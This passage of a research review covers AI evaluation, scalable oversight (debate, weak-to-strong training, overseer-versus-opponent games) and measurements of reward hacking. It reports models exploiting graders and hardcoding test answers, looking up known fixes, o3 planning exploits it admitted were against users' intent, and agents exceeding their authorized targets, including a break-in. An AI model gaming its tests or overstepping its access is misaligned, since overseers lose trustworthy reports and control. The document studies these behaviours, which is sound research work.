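| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the models to solve problems barely changed how well the smallest one checked, made the 3-billion-parameter model worse at checking, and helped only the largest. Training them to check, however, improved their solving. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model trained only to check solved 38.4% of problems, compared with 38.9% for the one trained to solve them, and used about a quarter as many tokens.

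So developers who let a policy grade itself, as DeepSeek does with V4, risk improving its answers without improving its grading. They can train both skills, but in this experiment the training relied on an answer key, which hard-to-check tasks lack.

A model can also learn to check without learning to produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tested this on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks for a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. A 1-billion-parameter model learned to recognize valid routes but produced none. The paper also proves that a model whose own answer probabilities serve as its reward can learn to check answers accurately while remaining very unlikely to write a correct one. An evaluator therefore doesn't always need the policy's skills, at least when a clear rule determines correctness.

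### When the advantage holds for facts

A model might be no better at checking an answer to a factual question than at giving one, because there is little to work out. Song and colleagues found roughly this in 2024. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers improved this by less than one percentage point.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that models are better at checking a fact than producing it, but only while they have seen it a moderate number of times. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten differently worded sentences about each. The models learned to confirm true statements and reject false ones before they could supply the answers themselves. With more training, most of them learned to do both and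 the gap closed. Training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models forgot how to produce the answers faster than they forgot how to recognize them.

The pattern also appears in frontier models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If two people disagree about a score and one is right, the model would support only the right person in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong person in 2.4% (0.20 × 0.12). In the rest, it would accept both scores or neither.

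The two studies may disagree because their wrong answers came from different sources. Song and colleagues had models check their own mistakes, which a model is likely to find plausible, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the false statements. An evaluator built from the policy is closer to the case Song and colleagues tested.

Checking also adapted slowly when facts changed. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A judge like this would reward a policy for outdated information. Smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones. Extra reasoning did not improve checking overall, and it made the GPT models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

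### Proof checkers

A proof checker doesn't have to become more capable as the policy improves, because it applies the same fixed rules to every step of a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find. *Trusting the Verifier*, a presentation from the TPTP project, which maintains test problems for theorem-proving software, points out that a weak checker is also easier to trust, because it accepts only small steps.

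Program verifiers apply the same principle to software. They need a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do, and usually some hints about why the program meets it. The verifier turns these into a list of statements to prove and passes them to an automatic solver. A successful proof covers every input, rather than only the ones in a test suite.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) used such verifiers to train policies with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. In one task, the policy received a correct program and its specification and had to supply the missing hints. On held-out problems based on real software repairs, the 35-billion-parameter policy's success rate rose from 3.1% to 68.8%. When the policy had to write both the program and the hints, its success rate rose from 56.3% to 100%. On a separate collection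 of programs, the same verifier graded policies of every size, as well as Claude Opus 4.7. The resource gap widened with each larger policy, but there was no sign that the verifier had become less reliable.

A strict evaluator can train a policy poorly, because the policy learns nothing from a hard proof if every attempt fails. Ma and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for the share of required statements that the verifier could prove. On the separate collection, this raised success at writing verified programs from 71.0% with a pass-or-fail reward to 93.5%.

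A policy can also get a program past the verifier by changing what it has to prove. One of the paper's examples is a program that searches a list for a value and returns its position, or the length of the list if the value is missing. The specification has three conditions:

- The result is between zero and the length of the list.
- If the result is less than the length, the value is at that position.
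- The value does not appear anywhere before that position.

Without the third condition, a program that always returns the length of the list would pass, though it never finds anything. A policy could also insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. Ma and colleagues added an audit that compares the specification with the original and searches for such assumptions. A complete, honest proof scored between 2 and 3 points, and an honest partial one between 0 and 1. Changing the specification lowered the score to 0 or less, and assuming the result lowered it to −2 or less.

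The audit can show that the policy didn't change the specification, but not that the specification matches what its writer meant. If a person had forgotten the third condition, the useless search program would pass both the verifier and the audit. Having a model write the specification doesn't remove the problem, since Ma and colleagues cite studies in which models wrote specifications that were too weak. The specifications for the real software repairs had a median length of 117 lines, so reviewing them takes work. A reviewed specification can be reused for every later attempt at the same task, but a new task needs a new specification.

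Even a sound specification may describe only part of the software. In a further experiment, the policy had to repair the real software and write a verified program that modeled the required behavior. The verifier checked that program but not the repair, which still needed tests. In the best results on held-out problems, 88.1% of attempts included a fully verified program, but only 72.5% produced a repair that passed the project's own tests.

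## Can a weaker evaluator supervise a stronger policy?

A proof checker can supervise a policy of any size, but most tasks don't have one, so developers rely on people or other models. If a weaker evaluator can tell a stronger policy's good outputs from its bad ones, a widening resource gap does little harm. Researchers call the problem of supervising more capable systems *scalable oversight*. Their experiments mostly measure the skill gap, and the results depend heavily on the task and on what help the evaluator gets.

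### Oversight as a contest

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. Its four games involve judging a debate, finding a hidden opponent in a group discussion, spotting deliberate flaws in programs, and containing an AI system in a simulated scenario.

The models played both roles, and the researchers gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. An overseer rated *G* beats an opponent rated *H* with probability

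1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

so it wins half the time when the ratings are equal.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. They model the relationship in three stages. Below some level of general capability, a model can't play the game and its game rating is flat. Above that level, the game rating rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, and then it is flat again.

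In the middle stage, the two slopes determine whether progress favors the overseer. Suppose the overseer's slope is 1.5 and the opponent's is 1. If both gain 200 points of general capability, the overseer gains 300 points in the game and the opponent gains 200. If they were evenly matched before, the overseer would now win 64% of the time. With the slopes reversed, the overseer would win 36% of the time.

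In debate, more capable models earned higher ratings as judges but not as debaters. This held for three of the four sets of questions, each with only 20 questions, while on the fourth both ratings were mostly flat. In the programming game, by contrast, the opponent's rating rose steeply with general capability and the overseer's hardly rose. Stronger models won more often as opponents because more of their altered programs worked well enough to count, not because they were better at hiding flaws.

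### Oversight in steps

A developer might bridge a large gap in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of the next. Suppose the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general capability, both slopes are 1, and the developer divides the 400 points into *n* equal steps. If the first overseer's game rating is *D* points below the final model's, the chance that every step succeeds is

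[1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − 400 + 400/*n*)/400))]ⁿ

| First overseer's game rating, compared with the final model's | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points ahead | 91% | 94% | 93% |
| Equal | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 400 points behind | 9% | 6% | 2% |

In the middle row, the overseer wins half the time with a single step. With two steps, the first overseer faces an intermediate model that is 200 points weaker than the final one, and wins 76% of the time. The intermediate model then oversees the final one with the same 200-point advantage. Both steps succeed 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76). In the bottom row, each of the two overseers is 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time, so both succeed about 6% of the time.

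Smaller steps make each contest easier but add chances to fail. In this model, they help only if the overseer would beat an opponent of its own general capability more than half the time. The overseer in the middle row would do so 91% of the time, and the one in the bottom row only half the time. An overseer could have this advantage if checking work is easier than producing it, but if checking is just as hard, extra steps make oversight more likely to fail.

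Engels and colleagues applied the method to their four games, using the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps for each. With a 400-point gap in general capability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the group discussion, 10.0% in the programming game and 9.4% in the simulated scenario. The debate figure is close to the 50% that a judge would get by guessing.

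All four estimates are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. In the programming game, even the strongest opponents beat the weakest overseers only about half the time, so the 10% estimate depends on the fitted lines continuing well beyond the data. The general direction is more plausible than the exact figures and fits the finding that evaluators catch fewer errors when a stronger model makes them.

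### Learning from a weaker teacher

A stronger model may also learn more from a weaker one than the weaker one knows. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a test of this in 2023, which they called *weak-to-strong generalization*. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it, researchers train a small model on correct labels, have it label new examples, and train a large model, the student, on those imperfect labels. They also train a copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. They then calculate

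performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 0.6 of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that in the original experiments, a student at about GPT-4's level recovered a substantial part of the gap with a supervisor at about GPT-2's level.

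*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether weaker models can supervise stronger ones, using 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students had 7 to 9 billion.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor, trained on the task | 79.2% |
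| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

On these averages, the students recovered 46% of the gap. However, the supervisors were weaker only in size, and they started out more skilled than the students because they had already trained on each task.

The students avoided many of their supervisors' errors. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student trained on correct labels got right. Students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 71.9% of these correctly. They probably knew much of the material already and could learn what the task required from the imperfect labels.

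Unfamiliar data can reverse the benefit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that the student did worse than its weak supervisor in 11 of 19 tests with different kinds of image corruption. This is a concern for reinforcement learning because it moves a policy's outputs away from those the evaluator was trained on.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. The student had to learn which of two chat answers people preferred, so the experiment used a weak evaluator to train a stronger one. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The Claude agents recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. One of their simpler methods,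 which recovered 0.75, kept only the half of the supervisor's labels that best fit patterns in the student's internal representations.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap when the student learned to check mathematics and 0.47 when it learned to check code. But when the researchers tried one of the methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy improved by only half a point, which was within the noise.

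The agents could also submit a student's predictions, as often as they liked, to a server that scored them against the correct labels. So although the student learned from weak labels, correct labels guided the agents' choice of method. Developers supervising a policy beyond their own abilities would lack such labels and would have to hope that a method chosen on easier tasks still worked.

Reinforcement learning is also a harder test than any of these, where a student learns from a fixed set of labels. A policy keeps producing new outputs and can find ones that even a much larger judge overrates.

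### Debate with a weaker judge

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed helping a weaker judge through *debate*, with two AI systems arguing for opposing answers. A judge who couldn't find a mistake might still recognize it when a debater pointed it out. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes mixed results from the best-known debate experiments, which date from 2024. Khan and co-authors found that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Kenton and co-authors found weak or no gains when the judge could see all the evidence. Some of debate's apparent advantage may also come from comparing it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation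 as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in both studies did worse under consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Elasky and colleagues removed that handicap. In their experiments, a strong model writes an answer and argues that it is right. In the debate version, a second copy of the model then agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

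| Task | Strong model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Judge's gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
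| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, and the small differences in the other two were within the noise. Where it helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. For training, this is more useful than rejecting fewer right answers, because training reinforces the errors that judges accept.

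The difference in problem-solving ability did not predict which judges would benefit from debate. Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could check both conditions before relying on debate. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so they might not need a full debate.

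People seem to benefit from debate more consistently than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. The human judges were not experts, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. The judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, while consultancy made no significant difference. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Even then, about a third of the answers were wrong, which makes them a poor training signal.

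Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Panels of up to seven AI judges did not do significantly better than the same judges had before the debate. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

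Very weak judges may do better when the two stronger models cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a shared answer. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% for the weakest judge but lowered them by about 3% for two stronger judges, which could apparently learn more from the debate.

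Most of these experiments test judges on finished arguments, without training the debaters. Carro and colleagues cite two exceptions from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that training by debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary feedback from an AI judge. Wells and colleagues found that training debaters against a weaker judge made them more accurate in mathematics, though they also learned to exploit the judge. Debate can therefore slow the growth of the proxy-gold gap, but neither result suggests that debate closes it.

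### Errors that models share

An evaluator can be as capable as its policy and still miss an error because it would have made the same one. Goel and colleagues measured how often this might happen by comparing models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers started from a measure that subtracts this effect:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

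If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, the measure is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is.

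The researchers then had nine AI judges grade other models' written answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model was right less often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% versus 51%).

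In a February 2025 study of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study doesn't include the current generation. If the trend has continued, replacing a judge with a stronger one from another company gives less independent checking than the new judge's accuracy suggests. The problem is probably worse when a developer builds the judge from the policy, as NVIDIA and DeepSeek have done.

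A student model also learns less from a weaker supervisor when the two make similar errors. In Goel and colleagues' training experiments, students gained the most on tasks where their errors differed most from the supervisor's. A small evaluator whose errors differ from the policy's may therefore be a useful addition to a large one that resembles the policy.

### How many human labels can a weak judge save?

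Developers can use a few human labels to correct an AI judge's average error. The judge scores many answers, people score a small sample of them, and the difference on that sample shows how far to adjust the judge's average. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) calculates how many human labels this can save when measuring a model's accuracy.

Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the largest possible saving is ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If *b* is the share of answers that are right, *a* is the share the judge accepts, and *J* is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, then

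ρ² = *J*² × *b*(1 − *b*) / (*a*(1 − *a*))

The saving can shrink quickly as the policy gets stronger. In the invented example at the beginning, policy A is right 60% of the time, *J* is 0.65, and the judge saves up to 47% of the human labels. For the stronger policy B, *J* is 0.35 and the same judge saves at most 19%.

Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the model's answers, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge saves at most half of the human labels, however many verdicts it gives. This condition is easy to meet when the model is strong. If the model is right 95% of the time, a judge with 94% accuracy meets it, and is less accurate than a judge that accepts every answer, which would be correct 95% of the time.

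In the researchers' tests on general knowledge questions and chat, using a judge often saved well under half of the labels. With yes-or-no verdicts, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters of the labels.

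The theorem concerns measurement, not training, but developers need measurements to know whether a proxy-gold gap has opened. It implies that they must keep collecting human labels even as policies overtake their judges. Those labels become harder to get when fewer people can do the task.

Without correction, a weak judge can rank models backwards. Suppose a judge grades several newer models against its own answers, and each model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. A model loses a point each time it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

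### Errors in answer keys

Answer keys written by people can fail in the same way. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. The answers are numerical so that they can be checked against a key instead of by an AI judge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, got 98% of the problems right.

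After the final runs, an automated analysis showed that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer could be right. The researchers' answer key allows for the conventions that the models chose, but the researchers warn that they may have missed other ambiguities. Even though experts wrote the problems, a key with only one answer to each of these two could have rejected correct work.

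Errors in an answer key matter more as the policy improves. Suppose a key is wrong on 4 of every 100 problems. If a policy solves 50 of the 100, the key rejects about 52 answers, 2 of which are right. If a policy solves 98, the same key rejects about 6 answers, 4 of which are right, so most of its rejections are mistakes.

If the answer key is wrong and none of the policy's answers in a group match it, the policy learns nothing from that problem. But if one answer happens to match the key's error, training makes the policy repeat that error more often.

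Experts can recheck the few problems where a strong policy disagrees with the answer key, which is much less work than rechecking the whole key. They would still miss any problem where the policy and the key make the same mistake.

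## Do newer models game their graders more often?

Comparing successive model releases can show what is happening to the most capable models, but it can't isolate causes the way an experiment can, because developers change many things at once. Several groups have counted how often released models exploit the graders of standard tests. These counts mostly concern the proxy-gold gap, or how far a passing score overstates real success, and their results conflict on whether it is widening or narrowing. Rogero (2026) reviewed the evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. Rogero concludes that newer models exploit graders in more sophisticated ways, but that evidence on whether they do so more often is mixed.

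### A steep rise and a sudden fall

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, made one of the broadest comparisons. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts at tasks from five benchmarks that have models run commands and use other tools as agents. It calls a pass *unearned* if the grader accepted it but the model hadn't solved the task. An unearned pass counts as a *violation* only if the record of the attempt shows a specific way around the grader, a knowing choice to use it, and a connection to the score.

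Language models made these judgments, and a second judge challenged each of the first judge's verdicts. Two of the researchers also labeled 39 attempts by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the AI judges' labels matched theirs on all 31.

The largest changes were on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems graded by tests. Each developer's first two models are compared on the tasks that both passed, and its newest model on the tasks that model passed.

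| Model | Tasks | Tasks with a violation (95% interval) | Tasks with any unearned pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% (15–38%) | 24% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 49 | 73% (60–84%) | 73% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% (4–25%) | 11% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% (1–7%) | 30% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% (59–76%) | 70% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% (0–4%) | 4% |

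The rise for Anthropic is probably understated, because Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one, and a task counted if any passing attempt contained a violation. For OpenAI, the size of the rise depends on the definition. GPT-5.1 Codex had many unearned passes, but there was rarely evidence in the record that it had knowingly exploited the grader. The rate rose from 2% to 68% counting only knowing exploitation, and from 30% to 70% counting all unearned passes.

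The steep rise was mainly on one benchmark. On the other four, no model had a violation rate above 13%, and most differences between generations involved only a few tasks. Of these four, Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, showed the clearest change. GPT-5.5 had a violation on 1 of 78 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 10, while GPT-6 Astra had none on 68.

Fable 5.1 passed more SWE-bench Pro tasks without violations than Fable 5 did, although its lower overall score could look like a loss of ability. Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 tasks it attempted, 39 of them with violations, while Fable 5.1 passed 36, 4 of them with violations. The number passed without a violation therefore rose from 13 to 32. By the same count, which also excludes other unearned passes, OpenAI's total rose from 31 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 92 for GPT-6 Astra. As a share of all tasks attempted, the proxy-gold gap shrank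 from 56 points to 6 for Anthropic and from 70 points to 4 for OpenAI.

A model that stops exploiting a task may fail it instead, which removes the task from the comparison. This explains little of the fall, because Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

Luo and colleagues nevertheless do not attribute the drop in violations to better alignment. Most of the violations that disappeared had involved finding the solution in a project's stored history. The researchers used existing records of test runs and did not equalize access to this history or to the internet, so some of the newer models may have had fewer opportunities to break the rules.

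### Open and closed environments

One way to measure the effect of access is to test the same model with and without it. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, did this in June 2026 for Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool. In the standard setting, models could search the web and the project's history. In the strict setting, Cursor removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access. These are the scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, with the Claude and GPT models at the highest effort setting that Cursor reported:

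| Model | Standard | Strict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 15 points in the standard setting but by only 6 in the strict one, so more than half of the apparent progress depended on access. The GPT models showed no similar rise. On SWE-bench Pro, open access added 20.7 points to Composer 2.5's score, 14.1 to Opus 4.8's and less than one to Opus 4.6's. Cursor published the least flattering result about its own model, Composer 2.5, which makes the comparison more credible, although the company also promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative.

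The score difference understates how often models look up answers. An AI auditor read 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-bench Pro and judged that the model had retrieved a known fix in 63% of its successes. Successes with a retrieved fix account for about 55 points of the model's 87.1% score, but the strict setting lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could apparently have solved about three quarters of those problems without looking up the fix, and perhaps looked it up because that took less work.

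Access to the grader matters as well as access to answers. In 2025, the independent evaluator METR tested OpenAI's o3 on two collections of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports exploitation in 0.7% of runs on HCAST and a rate more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, where the model could read the entire scoring program. METR suggests this access as one explanation for the higher rate, but the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

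*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested the effect of access more directly by restricting which files agents could read, protecting the grader and checking intermediate steps. Across 13 models, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models had the same abilities in both settings, so most of the exploitation depended on weaknesses in the environment that developers could fix.

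### Ability, need and inclination

A more capable model is better at finding exploits, but it also needs them less because it can solve more tasks honestly. Newer models can therefore game their graders more often on one benchmark and less often on another, depending on which effect is stronger.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results for stronger models. Agents wrote 30 complete programs, from a simple data parser to an operating system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test might require both in a single query. Nearly all models passed the visible tests, but weaker models failed many more of the hidden ones.

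Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates a reward hacking gap. It directly measures how far the visible tests overrate a program, but it doesn't show why. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored answers to the visible tests, which is clearly an exploit. Other programs had features that worked separately but not together, which may just be poor engineering. Stronger models probably do better on this benchmark largely because they are better programmers.

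*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating on tasks that even a capable model cannot pass honestly. The researchers changed the tests for existing programming problems so that they contradicted the written instructions. They told models to follow the instructions, so any pass meant that a model had broken the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks in one set of altered software problems and 54% in another. In November 2025, NIST, the US government's standards institute, summarized the main result as showing that more capable models generally cheat at higher rates. The paper reports an exception in Anthropic's newer Claude models, which cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

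The two benchmarks' results are compatible because a stronger model can earn a better hidden score on SpecBench by writing a better program. A model can pass ImpossibleBench only by cheating, so extra ability there helps only models that are inclined to cheat.

The inclination to game graders also varies among models of similar ability. The tasks in Thaman's tests had honest solutions, and the instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and o3 completed 87.9%, so how often they succeeded can't explain why their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%.

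Instructions can change a model's behavior without changing its ability. On one set of impossible problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1% of the time with a strict one that told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the instructions. In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by asking for human help, and GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

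Simply forbidding exploitation was less effective in METR's tests. On one task, o3 planned to exploit the grader in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, these differences may be due to chance. The prompts that worked in ImpossibleBench gave the model something else to do when it got stuck.

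After o3 had planned one exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intentions. It answered no every time, so it was not simply confused about what people wanted. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had attempted its tasks, even though they had a financial incentive to score well. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as misreporting their time.

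### Fixed tests and harder tasks

Newer models can exploit graders less often on a fixed benchmark but just as often in practice, if developers give them harder tasks. Suppose a model exploits the grader on half of the tasks it can't solve honestly. If it can't solve 40% of a benchmark's tasks honestly, its exploit rate is 20%. If its successor behaves the same way when stuck but gets stuck on only 10% of those tasks, the rate falls to 5%. The rate returns to 20% if developers give the successor harder tasks and it gets stuck on 40% of them.

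In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave models 154 difficult programming problems in an environment that made it easy to game the grader. They found no significant trend over time in how often models did so, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. But models that solved more problems also gamed the grader less, so they could not rule out that the gaming had moved to harder tasks.

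Nine problems in their benchmark had faulty tests, such as ones that accepted only one of several correct answers. OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5, wrote test answers directly into its program on 0.7% of the 145 sound problems and on four of the nine faulty ones. Anthropic's agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on 2.1% of the sound problems and on three of the faulty ones. Nine problems are too few to estimate a rate, but the difference fits the idea that models exploit graders more when honest work doesn't pass.

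To test the effect of difficulty, Thaman made tasks harder without adding new ways to exploit them. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and misleading files. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
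| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploitation rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be reliable individually, but it is unlikely that all 13 rose by chance. Exploitation also became more common in longer sequences of tasks, and rose sharply at the fifth step, the first where the grader used criteria or data that agents couldn't check.

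In SpecBench, too, among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Developers now assign models much longer projects than they did a year or two ago. So even if stronger models exploit any given task less often, their average rate of exploitation across all their work could stay the same or rise.

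But need is only part of why models game their graders. Opus 4.8 retrieved fixes for many problems it could probably have solved, and Luo and colleagues found large changes in gaming between generations on the same tasks.

### Reversals within each company

Claude models were the exceptions in the earlier studies, but their improvement did not last. In 2025, newer Claude versions cheated less on ImpossibleBench, and Thaman measured an exploit rate of 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0% for the later Claude 4.5 models. In 2026, Cursor found a higher rate of gaming in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.6, and Luo and colleagues found an even higher rate in Fable 5, followed by a lower rate in Fable 5.1.

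OpenAI's models followed a similar path. They were the exception in Cursor's comparison, whose newest OpenAI model was GPT-5.5. According to Rogero, METR then found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same set of software tasks. That fits the 68% violation rate on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-6 Astra, one major release later, had a rate of zero.

Exploitation reversed too quickly to follow directly from capability. Training choices probably matter a great deal, though differences in test conditions may account for some of the swings. A model's exploit rate in one environment also may not carry over to another. Opus 4.6 gained less than a point from open access in Cursor's comparison, but Rogero reports that METR saw it try exploits in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks.

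### Models that recognize a test

Training against known exploits can lower these rates by making a model less inclined to exploit graders in general, but it may only teach the model to avoid the exploits that developers can detect. Penalizing detected exploits can also teach a model to hide them. METR warned in 2025 that if the obvious cases disappeared, evaluators would need to look more carefully before concluding that the problem was solved.

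Rogero recounts several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks to look for information that would help them score well. The most serious was a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

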